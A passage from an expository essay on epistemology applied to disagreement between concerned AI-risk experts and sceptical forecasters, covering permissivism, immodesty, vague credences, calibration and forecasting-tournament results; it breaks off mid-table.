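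Dai's complaint that Hanson doesn't explain how to become pre-rational is harder to answer. The robot can see that it should have the same credence however the programmer's coin landed, but it can't work out from the condition what that credence is. The two experts could likewise agree that they should share a prior and still disagree about what it should be. In the comments on Demski's post, Hanson answers that he was proposing one more constraint on rationality, and that it is too much to ask for a method of becoming fully rational from any starting point. That is fair, but it means the experts can learn from his argument that something is wrong without learning which way either of them should revise their prior.

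An obvious suggestion is to average everyone's priors. One commenter imagines that everyone rolls a die at birth for each of many propositions and takes a tenth of the roll as her prior. The average prior is 0.35, and the commenter sees no reason to replace one worthless number with another. Someone else replies that averaging at least removes noise. A person who adopts 0.35 before she knows her roll improves her expected Brier score by about 0.029, whether the proposition is true or false. But if she has already rolled a six, she judges the change using her credence of 0.60, and so expects moving to 0.35 to make her score about 0.063 worse.

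Demski thinks that people should average their beliefs, but not their values, when these differ only through genetic chance. This advice is harder to apply if priors depend on attitudes to epistemic risk, as Pettigrew suggests. An expert who would rather risk a large error than settle for a middling credence seems to differ from a cautious one partly in her values.

Demski also doubts whether pre-priors make sense. No real person was ever waiting to find out which prior she would get, so it isn't obvious why she should care what she would have believed then. He would prefer a condition on people's actual credences. For example, a robot's prior could allow for cosmic rays altering its memory, so that the robot repairs a belief when it learns that a ray has hit where that belief is stored. The concerned expert who lowered her credence to 0.155 because her colleagues might have biased her did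 something similar without needing a pre-prior.

### White's pills

Roger White's arbitrariness objection to permissivism raises a similar problem without pre-priors. Simpson (2017), in *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection*, gives a version with credences. Suppose your evidence allows a credence of either 0.2 or 0.6. You can study the evidence and form a judgement, or take one of two pills at random, one of which will give you a credence of 0.2 and the other 0.6. Your credence will be rational either way, so a permissivist seems to have no reason to prefer studying the evidence. White thinks this is absurd and concludes that permissivism is false.

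Schoenfield replies that the answer depends on your standards for judging evidence. If the pill changes your credence without changing your standards, it may leave you with a credence that doesn't meet your own standards. If it changes your standards too, you will be satisfied afterwards, but you have to decide whether to take it beforehand, when you still expect to get closer to the truth by keeping your present standards.

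Schoenfield spells out this confidence in terms of expected scores. Suppose someone offers the two experts a pill that will leave them with a credence of 0.20 or 0.001, with equal probability. Because each is immodest, each expects a worse score from taking the pill than from keeping their own credence, as with the earlier coin toss between their credences, so both should refuse.

In *Meditations on Beliefs Formed Arbitrarily*, Schoenfield shows why wanting the truth isn't enough for this argument. Suppose one coin toss decides whether a wall will be red or blue, and another decides which colour it will look to you. You start with a credence of 0.5 in red and will move to 0.8 or 0.2 depending on how the wall looks. The move is as likely to bring you closer to the truth as to take you further away. Under the Brier score, you expect it to worsen your score from 0.25 to 0.34. If you instead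 measure inaccuracy by the straight distance between your credence and the truth, you expect a score of 0.5 whether or not you move, so you have no reason to avoid the move.

Schoenfield, like Gibbard, gives a practical reason for caring about accuracy in the immodest way. If you are unsure whether a nearby post office is still open, you might want your future self to walk there if she is mailing a wedding present that can wait, but to drive to a more distant one if she is mailing an urgent job application. If she had your present credence, she would make the choice you want in each case.

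Immodesty can therefore explain why you shouldn't exchange your credence for one picked at random, but it doesn't settle whether you should keep a credence you already got at random. If the sceptic unknowingly took a pill last night and woke up with a credence of 0.20, he would expect 0.20 to be more accurate than his old credence of 0.001. Schoenfield acknowledges that this is odd. Her advice amounts to not taking the pill, but not worrying if you find out you took it.

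This advice conflicts with a version of Reflection, which says that if you know you will rationally come to have a certain credence after learning more, you should have it already. White imagines someone in G. A. Cohen's position who gets an offer from Oxford and a rejection from Harvard. He now knows which view of the philosophical distinction he will come to hold, but it would be crazy to adopt it just because the letters have arrived. Schoenfield argues that you should defer to your better-informed future self only if that self will have your present standards. Similarly, an atheist needn't believe a priest about miracles just because the priest knows more about the Bible.

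The same reply works against Hanson. Pre-rationality requires a pre-agent to trust whatever prior it is about to receive, and someone who wouldn't trust every prior she might have had can reject that requirement. The concerned expert can then say that a catastrophe would be just as likely if she had the sceptic's prior, and that she would have been wrong about it. This position is consistent, but the sceptic can take it too. Schoenfield accepts that, if several sets of standards are rational, people whose standards lead them to more true beliefs are just lucky.

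### Standards that suit the person

Simpson thinks Schoenfield has only moved the arbitrariness from credences to standards. When the concerned expert judges the sceptic's standards by her own, she finds they make him less accurate, which seems a reason to call them irrational. Schoenfield can reply that rational standards don't have to be the most accurate. But very inaccurate standards surely aren't rational, and Simpson doubts there is a principled limit on how inaccurate rational standards can be.

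He suggests instead that different standards suit people with different abilities, much as different software suits different hardware. In his example, the fictional detectives Veronica Mars and Nancy Drew study the same file. Mars is good at spotting liars, so she weighs each witness's statement separately. Drew isn't, but she is good at seeing how a large body of evidence fits together, so she judges the statements as a whole. Mars ends up 70% confident that one suspect is guilty, and Drew 70% confident that the other is. Each has a long record of success with her own method. Mars's record gives her a good reason to use her method, but it doesn't imply that Drew's is worse.

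This answer is stronger than Schoenfield's because a record of solved cases gives us a reason to trust a method without relying on the method itself. It may partly apply to the AI experts too. Someone who has built models may do best by thinking about how they work, while an experienced forecaster may do best by asking how often similar predictions have come true. But neither has a record of forecasting catastrophes over a century. Simpson requires only a good reason to think a method suits the person using it, and short-range successes might provide one.

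Even then, he concedes that two people who know each other's track records may have to move their views closer together. They can most easily justify holding firm when each knows only how well their own method works. The concerned expert can't claim this about a disagreement with a superforecaster, because superforecasters are identified by their track records.

### Luck and the right university

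In *Lucky to be rational*, Elga (2008) says that learning about an irrelevant influence on your beliefs should make you less confident only if it suggests that you broke your own standards. In one of his two versions of Cohen's story, Oxford and Harvard teach the same standards, but students trust the local experts too much. A graduate who learns this should doubt his conclusions. Elga compares him to a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then realizes that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that can impair her reasoning without her noticing. She should doubt her calculation even if it is correct.

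In the other version, the two universities teach different standards, and their students apply them perfectly. Elga thinks a graduate who learns this can stay as confident as before and consider himself lucky to have gone to the right university. He may still feel uneasy, because he has no independent reason to trust his standards. But nobody has an independent reason to trust their most basic standards, whether or not a coin toss determined them, so Elga attributes the unease to a general sceptical worry that the story merely brings to mind.

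He also argues that it must sometimes be reasonable to say "I got lucky". In his example, Jill's parents tossed a coin when she was a baby to decide whether to give her a drug that would make arguments for God's existence seem more persuasive. They show her a video of the coin toss and an old newspaper report about it. She should believe them, and she will still have some opinion about God after thinking it over. If the drug affects even that final opinion, she has to accept that it depends on a coin toss. If accepting this were unreasonable, no reasonable person could ever learn such a thing about herself.

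This shows that Jill can reasonably have an opinion, but it is less clear that she can be as confident as someone whose parents left her alone. Schechter's *Luck, Rationality, and Explanation* gives a reason to think she can't. Suppose God gave you your standards. In one case he chose the correct ones because he wanted you to know the truth, and in another he tossed coins to choose among many coherent sets. You have no independent check on your standards in either case, but the coin tosses are much more worrying. Elga's explanation can't account for this difference. Schechter's explanation is that in the coin case, you can't explain why your standards would be right.

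By people's ordinary standards, a theory is less plausible if it treats something striking as an accident, and it would be striking if someone's judgements about a difficult subject were reliable by accident. Schechter concludes that you can have reason, by your own standards, to lower your confidence when you learn where those standards came from. He allows a possible exception for the most basic rules of reasoning, because some philosophers, including David Lewis, have argued that nobody can rationally doubt those. An expert's habits in weighing theoretical arguments about AI are not that basic, and she can doubt them while still using them.

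The two experts have less reason than the Oxford graduate to call themselves lucky. Schoenfield, who mostly agrees with Elga, is more confident that people can keep beliefs they absorbed in childhood than beliefs they acquired at graduate school. Childhood standards shape most of what a person later believes, so they are likely to fit with her other beliefs, whereas standards she picks up as an adult may conflict with her earlier ones. Experts who first thought seriously about AI risk as adults are therefore in the more worrying position. A safety researcher who accepts a weak argument because her colleagues do, or a forecaster who dismisses a strong one because his colleagues do, is more like the pilot than the lucky graduate.

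### How people came to be in the camps

The studies of AI experts provide little evidence about which of these stories is true. The researchers who ran the 2023 collaboration recruited people because of their opinions, which explains why the two groups were so far apart but not how their members came to be worried or unworried. Many of the earlier tournament's experts had attended effective altruism meetings, but the meetings may have made some of them worried, or people who were already worried may have been more likely to attend.

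Selection can make a group nearly unanimous even if its members don't influence each other. Suppose 1,000 students hear the arguments for AI risk and 100 find them convincing. If 60 of those 100 go into AI safety, and only nine of the other 900 do, then 87% of the new researchers will be worried, even though the arguments convinced only 10% of the students. A forecasting group could become sceptical in the same way if members who found the arguments convincing left to work on AI safety.

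This selection weakens any argument from how many people in a field share a view. If only worried people become safety researchers, an outsider can't infer much from the fact that most safety researchers are worried. An expert who was already convinced when she joined shouldn't treat her colleagues' agreement as strong support either, because they would agree with her whether or not they were right. But the selection doesn't undermine her original reasons, since she didn't get the view from her colleagues.

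Colleagues can also change an expert's views after she joins a field. If they showed her new facts, she has evidence she can share with the other camp. If she can't point to anything she learned, she may have adopted their standards or trusted them too much. The tournament and the collaboration began with people who had already formed their views, so neither can show which of these happened. An expert who kept notes from before she joined her field could at least check which explanation fits her own case.

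## Self-doubt, vague credences and camps made of many people

The proof that a person expects her own credences to be the most accurate describes an ideal thinker whose credences are exact and coherent, and it applies to one person at a time. Real experts doubt themselves, and may suspect that their colleagues shaped their credences more than the evidence did. They often have only a rough idea of the probabilities, so an expert may not know whether her credence in AI catastrophe is 0.15 or 0.25. They also disagree with members of their own camp.

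### Doubting one's own rationality

An expert can doubt her own reliability and still be immodest in Lewis's sense. In *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, Christensen (2026) argues that a person's confidence should reflect the evidence that she is fallible. For example, a teacher who learns that people mark papers differently when the name at the top sounds white and male should be less sure of his own marks, even if he has never noticed such a bias in himself. Lewis's condition requires only that a person not expect any other particular credence to be more accurate than her own. The concerned expert lowered her credence from 0.20 to 0.155 because she might be biased, and she now expects 0.155 to be more accurate than any other number.

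Christensen's principle is itself a disputed philosophical claim, so by its own standard nobody should be very confident of it, and someone who follows it may come to doubt that she is being rational. Elga suggested in 2010 that a view of this kind could make an exception for itself. Christensen replies that anyone who stayed fully confident in such a view would have to explain how she found the truth about rationality when so many other philosophers missed it. A modest person should hesitate to believe that about herself.

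Christensen instead accepts the doubt, and illustrates it with a philosophy student called Modini. She is considering Newcomb's problem, in which you choose whether to take one box or two after someone has predicted your choice and filled the boxes accordingly. The arguments alone would make her 95% confident in taking both. But she learns that only a little over 70% of decision theorists agree, while more than 20% would take one box, so she lowers her credence to 75%. Then she meets some older students who think that rational people trust their own judgement and ignore evidence of their fallibility. She has good reason to think they know more about rationality than she does, so she concludes that they are probably right. Yet she keeps her credence at 75%, which is irrational according to their theory.

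Philosophers call this epistemic akrasia, which means believing something you think it is irrational for you to believe. Many, including Titelbaum, consider it incoherent. Modini answers that she would rather be right than rational. She expects that ignoring her own fallibility would make her beliefs less accurate, so staying at 0.75 makes sense to her. Horowitz and Christensen have both defended akrasia this way, for cases where a person has good reason to expect the rational belief to differ from the accurate one. Modini's expectation that her own credences are the most accurate seems to justify her modesty about everything else.

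Christensen now thinks this defence fails in other cases. Armod is a student with the same history as Modini, except that the older students have also persuaded him to measure inaccuracy by straight distance, as Maher does. With a credence of 0.75 in taking both boxes, he should expect these penalties:

| Credence in taking both boxes | Expected straight distance | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
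| 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.188 |
| 0.95 | 0.275 | 0.228 |

By the measure he accepts, Armod expects the credence he gave up to be more accurate than the one he has. He also thinks the old credence is more rational, so he can't give Modini's answer. But 0.75 still seems a reasonable response to what he knows. Similarly, if a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads, 0.6 is the right credence in heads, whatever a person thinks about measuring accuracy.

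Christensen concludes that a person can believe rationally without thinking about expected accuracy. If a die has landed on two in a sixth of many rolls, her credence that the next roll will be a two should be 1/6, even if she has never heard of a scoring rule or thinks that credences can't be accurate. If she also accepts the Brier score, she will expect 1/6 to score best, but only because that is already her credence.

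On this view, it matters why a person thinks her credence is irrational. The reason is usually also a reason to doubt what she believes. Suppose people short of oxygen get a kind of calculation right only a sixth of the time. Someone who learns that he is short of oxygen should then have a credence of about 1/6 in his answer, even if he has no concept of rationality. Armod's reason is different, because the fact that he listened to other people's opinions doesn't suggest that taking both boxes is a mistake.

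The concerned expert could be in either position. If she learns that people in her job tend to absorb their colleagues' fears, she has a reason to lower her credence. But some philosophers think moral considerations help determine what it is rational to believe. If one of them convinced her that it is irrational to hold beliefs that could cause a panic, she would still have no reason to think a catastrophe less likely.

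Christensen's argument assumes only that a beginner like Armod can reasonably accept the straight-distance measure from people he has reason to think know more. One could object that he should have noticed the measure's flaw, which is that it favours certainty about coins that are only slightly biased. But if his deference can be reasonable, the claim that each AI expert expects to be the most accurate describes what follows from their credences under a strictly proper measure, and not necessarily what the experts themselves think. An outsider can calculate that Armod's 0.75 does best under the Brier score while Armod believes that 0.95 would be more accurate.

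### Whether an ideal thinker could doubt herself

Accuracy-first epistemologists try to derive every rule of rational belief from the pursuit of accuracy. Carr (2019), in *A modesty proposal*, argues that they have trouble explaining how an ideally rational person could doubt her own rationality. In Carr's example, Jane has a credence of 0.5 in some hypothesis. A reliable friend tells her that someone has almost certainly put "agnosticillin" in her tea, a drug that makes people's credences too high or too low for their evidence without their noticing. Jane did not take the drug and is perfectly rational, but she can't know this. She has no more reason to think her credence is too high than too low, so she keeps it at 0.5, but she should be unsure whether 0.5 is the rational credence.

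In accuracy-first epistemology, the rational priors are the ones you get by following the right rule for pursuing accuracy. One candidate rule is to choose the prior whose worst possible accuracy score is best. Carr assumes that an ideally rational person knows the right rule, knows which measures of accuracy are acceptable, and can see what follows from them. She can therefore work out which priors and which way of updating are rational, so she can't be in doubt about either.

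That leaves doubt about what her evidence is, which Carr illustrates with Timothy Williamson's example of an unmarked clock. The minute hand moves in one-minute steps, and a glance tells Jane its position only to within a minute either way. If the clock reads 4:21, she learns that it reads 4:20, 4:21 or 4:22, and it seems she should give each a credence of 1/3. But she has this evidence only if the clock reads 4:21. If it read 4:20, for example, her evidence would be that it reads 4:19, 4:20 or 4:21. So she should be only a third confident that she has the evidence she actually has.

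A person who plans for accuracy in the usual way would never end up in this state. Jane gets the evidence "4:20 to 4:22" only when the clock reads 4:21, so she could plan to become certain of 4:21 whenever she gets it. That plan would always give her a perfect score, whereas dividing her credence equally among the three times gives her a total Brier penalty of 0.67. But to carry it out she would have to know exactly which evidence she had, and she doesn't learn that from a glance at the clock.

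Carr traces the problem to how philosophers evaluate plans. They usually score a credence in every possible situation, including those where the person wouldn't have it, but they score a plan for responding to some evidence only in situations where the person would get that evidence. Carr suggests separating the evidence that guides the planner from the evidence she would have in each situation. If Jane considers 4:20, 4:21 and 4:22 equally likely, and her plan for "4:20 to 4:22" is scored at all three times, the best plan gives each time a credence of 1/3.

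This repair allows only for doubt about evidence. Carr concedes that accuracy-first epistemology may be unable to accommodate doubt about priors and updating, and that this might even show that the approach is untenable. Armod's case suggests that we could instead drop the assumption that an ideal thinker knows how to measure accuracy. Carr makes this assumption because it is hard to say what a rational person should do when she is unsure which rules are rational.

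The concerned expert can wonder whether 0.20 is the rational credence without being any less immodest. But a philosopher who explains rationality by accuracy alone may find it hard to say how she could be both ideally rational and unsure of her prior.

### Credences without exact numbers

A vague credence, which philosophers also call an imprecise one, is a range instead of a single number. Suppose an expert's credence in catastrophe is 0.05 to 0.30. She is more confident of catastrophe than of an event with a 2% chance, and less confident of it than of a fair coin landing heads. But she is neither more nor less confident of catastrophe than of drawing the one marked ball from a bag of ten. She isn't equally confident of both either, because if she were, taking an unmarked ball out of the bag would make her more confident of the draw than of catastrophe, and it doesn't. Philosophers represent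 her opinion by a set of coherent credences, which together give catastrophe every value from 0.05 to 0.30.

Lyon (2015) agrees with Schoenfield that people have vague credences, and argues in *Vague Credence* that credences are often, and perhaps always, vague to some degree. An expert's credence in an AI catastrophe is a likely example, since it is hard to imagine what would make 0.20 a better description of her opinion than 0.21.

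Joyce thinks that some evidence requires a vague credence. *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences* (Schoenfield 2017) explains Joyce's view with two coins. You know that one is fair, so your credence in heads should be 0.5. All you know about the other is that its chance of landing heads is between 0.05 and 0.95. Joyce argues that a credence of 0.5 for the second coin would treat the other possible chances as if you had reason to rule them out, so your credence should be the whole range.

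Unfortunately for Joyce, who also defends immodesty, the two ideas conflict. In 2012 Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for vague credences. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, generalise the result slightly. They show that the following assumptions are inconsistent if credences can be ranges:

- A credence's inaccuracy is a number that depends only on the credence and the truth.
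- A small change in a range changes its score only slightly.
- As far as accuracy is concerned, a rational person considers only her own credence rational.
- If she considers a credence rational, she must also consider rational any other that does at least as well whatever happens.

To see why, suppose two different ranges got the same score if a catastrophe happened. One of them would do at least as well as the other if there was no catastrophe, so it would do at least as well whatever happened. A person with the other range would then have to consider both rational, which the third assumption forbids. So no two ranges can get the same score if a catastrophe happens.

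A range of 0.05–0.20 can change gradually to 0.10–0.30 by two routes. The lower end can rise first, passing through 0.10–0.20, or the upper end can rise first, passing through 0.05–0.30. On both routes, the score changes smoothly from the same starting value to the same final value, so it takes every value in between. Some range on the first route must therefore have the same score as a different range on the second. Exact credences avoid the problem because there is only one direct route from one number to another.

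Allowing the score to jump doesn't help unless it jumps almost everywhere. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler report that Joyce responds by denying that a single number can generally measure the inaccuracy of a vague credence. They would rather replace the third assumption with what they call mild immodesty, under which a person considers her own credence rational but may consider others rational too. With a few further assumptions about closeness to the truth, they prove that a vague credence must get the same score as some exact credence within its range. One such measure uses the midpoint, so 0.05–0.30 would score the same as 0.175. Its drawback is that a person with no idea whether something is true, whose credence is 0 to 1, scores the same as someone with excellent evidence for a credence of 0.5.

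Schoenfield also proves that, if scores are numbers, then for any vague credence there is an exact one that does just as well whatever happens. She concludes that a concern for accuracy can't require anyone to have a vague credence. She extends the argument to measures that don't use numbers, but only for ranges centred on 0.5, such as the one for the second coin. The extension therefore doesn't cover 0.05–0.30. If Joyce is right that some evidence requires vague credences, rationality must require something besides accuracy. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler accept this. They think a vague credence reflects how good a person's evidence is, not how close she is to the truth.

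Other philosophers and statisticians are still looking for ways to score ranges. *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* argues that vague credences come out best only when certain measures of accuracy are combined with certain rules for choosing between credences. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) describes an attempt at a strictly proper score for ranges, but whoever will use the forecast has to tell the forecaster about their own preferences, because she can't resolve her indecision alone. Such a score might help a government get honest ranges from AI experts, but it wouldn't give an expert a reason, independent of anyone else's preferences, to expect her own range to be the most accurate.

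### What an expert with a vague credence can still claim

She can still rule out numbers outside her range. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, show that under any strictly proper rule, a number outside a range has a worse expected score than the nearer end of the range, whichever credence in the range is used to calculate it. Someone whose credence is 0.05–0.30 can therefore expect 0.05 to be more accurate than the sceptic's 0.001. Under the Brier score, the expected advantage is between 0.002 and 0.027, depending on which credence in her range she uses.

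She can't say this about every number in her range. If 0.05 is the right credence, the sceptic's 0.001 should score better than both 0.30 and the midpoint, 0.175. So if the midpoint determines her range's score, she can't definitely expect to beat him, although he still expects to beat her. With a narrower range, such as 0.15–0.25, she could definitely expect to win.

If the sceptic's credence is also a range, it may overlap with hers. Suppose his is 0.0001–0.02 and hers is 0.01–0.30. Neither can rule out the numbers from 0.01 to 0.02, so they disagree less sharply than their midpoints suggest.

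Someone who has to report a single number must also decide how to choose it from her range. Schervish and colleagues consider the cautious rule of reporting the number whose worst expected score is best. For a range of 0.05–0.30, this rule gives 0.30 under the Brier score. Another expert with the same range might report the midpoint, 0.175. Some of the variation in published forecasts could therefore come from how people turn rough opinions into numbers.

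One could instead deny that the expert's credence is a range. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, argues that evidence of this kind calls for uncertainty about what to believe, which a person can have while her credences are exact. The immodesty theorem would then apply to the expert, but she would also have the kind of doubt that accuracy-first epistemology has trouble explaining.

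An expert could also replace her range with a number. Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield argue in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily* that, under the standard accuracy-based approaches, it can be rational to move from a range to an exact number and back again without new evidence. They propose an account, based on Horowitz's idea of accurate guessing, that allows the move to an exact number but never the move back. On either account, an expert whose range is 0.05–0.30 could settle on 0.20 for no particular reason, like the capricious permissivist described earlier.

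### Camps as groups

Even if every expert has an exact credence, a camp as a whole doesn't. In the 2023 collaboration, the concerned group's final median was 20%. Because the group had 11 members, this was the sixth-highest forecast, and nobody had arrived at it by weighing the whole camp's reasons. A group's overall figure can also hide a wide range of opinion. In 2022 the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI if artificial general intelligence, roughly AI able to do all human work cheaply, arrives by 2070. The overall figure for the 11 forecasters was 38%, but their individual estimates ran from 4% to 98%.

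Members of a camp may therefore expect some opponents to be more accurate than some colleagues. The table applies the Brier score to five of the final figures from the 2023 collaboration, treating each as one person's exact credence. It shows how much larger each person in the left-hand column expects the others' penalties to be than their own.

| Who is judging | Median sceptic, 0.0012 | Most worried sceptic, 0.02 | Least worried concerned, 0.024 | Median concerned, 0.20 | Most worried concerned, 0.55 |
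|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.0005 | 0.040 | 0.301 |
| Most worried sceptic | 0.0004 | 0 | 0.00002 | 0.032 | 0.281 |
| Least worried concerned | 0.0005 | 0.00002 | 0 | 0.031 | 0.277 |
| Median concerned | 0.040 | 0.032 | 0.031 | 0 | 0.123 |
| Most worried concerned | 0.301 | 0.281 | 0.277 | 0.123 | 0 |

The least worried member of the concerned camp expects both sceptics to be much more accurate than the other two concerned members. The most worried sceptic expects the least worried concerned member to be more accurate than the median sceptic. Even the median concerned member expects the most worried concerned member to be less accurate than either sceptic.

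That last comparison depends on the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score, the median concerned participant expects the most worried one to do better than the median sceptic. But the least worried concerned participant expects the median sceptic to do better than both the median and the most worried concerned participants. "Each camp expects to be the most accurate" should therefore be read as a claim about individuals. Each person with exact, coherent credences expects them to be more accurate than any other particular set of credences, including those of people in the same camp.

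Treating a camp's median as if it were a person's credence can also lead to incoherence. Suppose a camp has three members with these credences:

| | Catastrophe from AIs acting against human wishes | Catastrophe from people misusing AI | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Second member | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Third member | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Median | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.65 |

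Each member's credences add up to 1, but the medians add up to 0.75. Adding 1/12 to each median would make them coherent and lower their total Brier score by about 0.02, whichever outcome occurred. The immodesty theorem therefore doesn't apply to the medians, although it applies to all three members.

Averages avoid this problem, because the average of several coherent sets of credences is also coherent. But a camp's average may not follow Bayes' rule even when every member does. Suppose two members have credences of 0.10 and 0.50 in catastrophe, and then learn of a laboratory result that they agree is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. They should move to about 0.31 and 0.80, which average 0.55, whereas a single person who started at the pair's original average of 0.30 should move to 0.63.

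A camp could still agree on an official credence and update it as a person would. If the concerned group had adopted its final average of 23.8%, that figure would have been immodest, meaning that anyone who held it would expect it to be the most accurate. But under the Brier score, any member whose own credence was below about 12% would have expected the sceptics' average of 0.46% to be more accurate than the camp's official figure.

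## Evidence that could separate the camps

An expert will expect whatever credence she adopts to be the most accurate. That expectation is itself a forecast, so someone has to compare her forecasts with what happened to measure how accurate she is.

Suppose two coherent forecasters answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. The first has a credence of 0.8 in every "yes", the second has 0.3, and 35 of the answers turn out to be yes. Their average Brier scores are:

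| Forecaster's credence | Score she expects for herself | Score she expects for the other | Her actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.23 |

The first forecaster expected the better score but scored much worse than the second. Her expected score of 0.16 depended only on how close 0.8 is to certainty, so choosing between forecasters by the scores they expect for themselves would always favor the most certain one.

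### Why coherent forecasters expect a good record

In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster must be certain she will be well calibrated in the long run. His theorem covers someone who forecasts a series of events one at a time, learns each outcome before the next forecast, and updates by Bayes' rule.

Let pᵢ be the forecaster's credence in the i-th event, and let xᵢ be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. When she makes the forecast, her expected value for xᵢ is pᵢ, so she expects the error xᵢ − pᵢ to be zero on average. This is true whatever errors she has made before, so she never expects her errors to build up in one direction. By her own credences, the average error over n forecasts has a standard deviation of at most 1 ÷ (2√n), which is 0.05 for 100 forecasts and 0.005 for 10,000. She is certain that the average error will shrink to zero as n grows without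 limit.

The same holds for any infinite selection from her forecasts, provided she picks each one using only what she knew when she made it. She is certain that about 80% of the events to which she gives 0.8 will happen, and equally certain of her calibration on Tuesdays or on questions about AI. Dawid thought this certainty was awkward for the theory of coherence, because real forecasters are often badly calibrated. If the first forecaster above treated her 100 questions as independent, she gave 35 or fewer yes answers less than one chance in a billion billion.

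In 2013 the philosopher Gordon Belot argued that Bayesian theory requires a kind of arrogance. Whatever a forecaster has seen so far, the next answers could be "yes" whenever her credence is below 0.5 and "no" whenever it is 0.5 or more. A long enough run of such answers would ruin any calibration record. Belot showed that sequences in which calibration fails are typical, in a topological sense that doesn't depend on anyone's probabilities. Yet a coherent forecaster gives those sequences a probability of zero.

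Jessi Cisewski and colleagues replied in 2018 that Belot's standard is self-defeating. In the same topological sense, the proportion of heads in an infinite series of tosses typically never converges, so anyone who met the standard would need extreme opinions about ordinary frequencies. This seems a good answer to the claim that coherent people are unreasonable to ignore typical sequences. Elga had earlier replied that the certainty depends on extending the addition rule for probabilities to infinitely many events, which a Bayesian may refuse to do.

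Neither reply makes a forecaster's confidence in her record count as evidence. Even without infinite sums, she must be at least 99% sure that her average error over 10,000 forecasts will be below 0.05. Both AI experts must be this sure about their own forecasts, but at most one can be right if they keep giving very different credences to the same events.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

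The 2022 persuasion tournament provides a record of the kind the experts need. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to what AI systems went on to achieve on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students:

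| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts had expected an AI to win Olympiad gold in 2030, and the superforecasters had expected it in 2035. If we treat each figure as a credence in a single event, the experts' average Brier score on these four results is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. Both are worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, but the experts did better than the superforecasters on all four.

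If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters', which would be strong evidence for the experts. But rapid improvement in AI models drove all four, so they are not independent. Any one result alone favours the experts by a factor of only two to four.

On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $3.50 from the experts and $4.50 from the superforecasters. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the experts had forecast 600,000 and the superforecasters 320,000. Experts may expect more progress in their own subjects than generalists do. That would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate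 on hydrogen, without making them better forecasters in general.

Over all 38 questions, neither superforecasters nor experts were clearly more accurate. The most and least accurate groups of tournament participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual superforecasters and experts did not beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

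The Forecasting Research Institute also compared participants' short-range accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. So far, then, the tournament's scores don't help an outsider choose between the camps.

More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of advanced AI, will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. A "yes" would therefore favour the experts by a factor of nine, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by a factor of about 1.09.

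### What the camps said would change their minds

The 2023 adversarial collaboration looked for near-term events that would reduce the camps' disagreement. Participants and researchers collected about 250 ideas for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's credences in catastrophe. They turned the best into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and set aside about an hour for each of four questions. For each question, participants estimated the probability of a "yes" and what their credence in catastrophe would be after one. The researchers calculated the credence after a "no" from these answers.

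The table gives median forecasts for some of the questions. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may come from different forecasters.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of "yes" | Concerned: risk after "yes" / "no" | Sceptical: chance of "yes" | Sceptical: risk after "yes" / "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
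| The computing power needed for a top result falls 100-fold within a month | 15% | 32% / 23.1% | 2% | 0.30% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction through AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Major powers declare war on each other for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
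| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

The median member of each group would not have changed their forecast at all in response to some much-discussed events, such as American economic growth averaging 4% a year or a law requiring tests before companies release AI systems. Among questions resolving by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, this meant superforecasters becoming worried, and for the concerned participants, alignment researchers becoming less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that participants treated such changes of mind as a sign that convincing new evidence had appeared.

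The best question for bringing the camps together was the first in the table, about the findings of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group. The researchers compared every sceptic with every concerned participant. For the median pair on this measure, whose pseudonyms were Blake and Yael, they calculated that the answer would remove 5.35% of the disagreement:

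| | Credence in catastrophe now | Chance of a dangerous finding | Credence after the finding | Credence after no finding |
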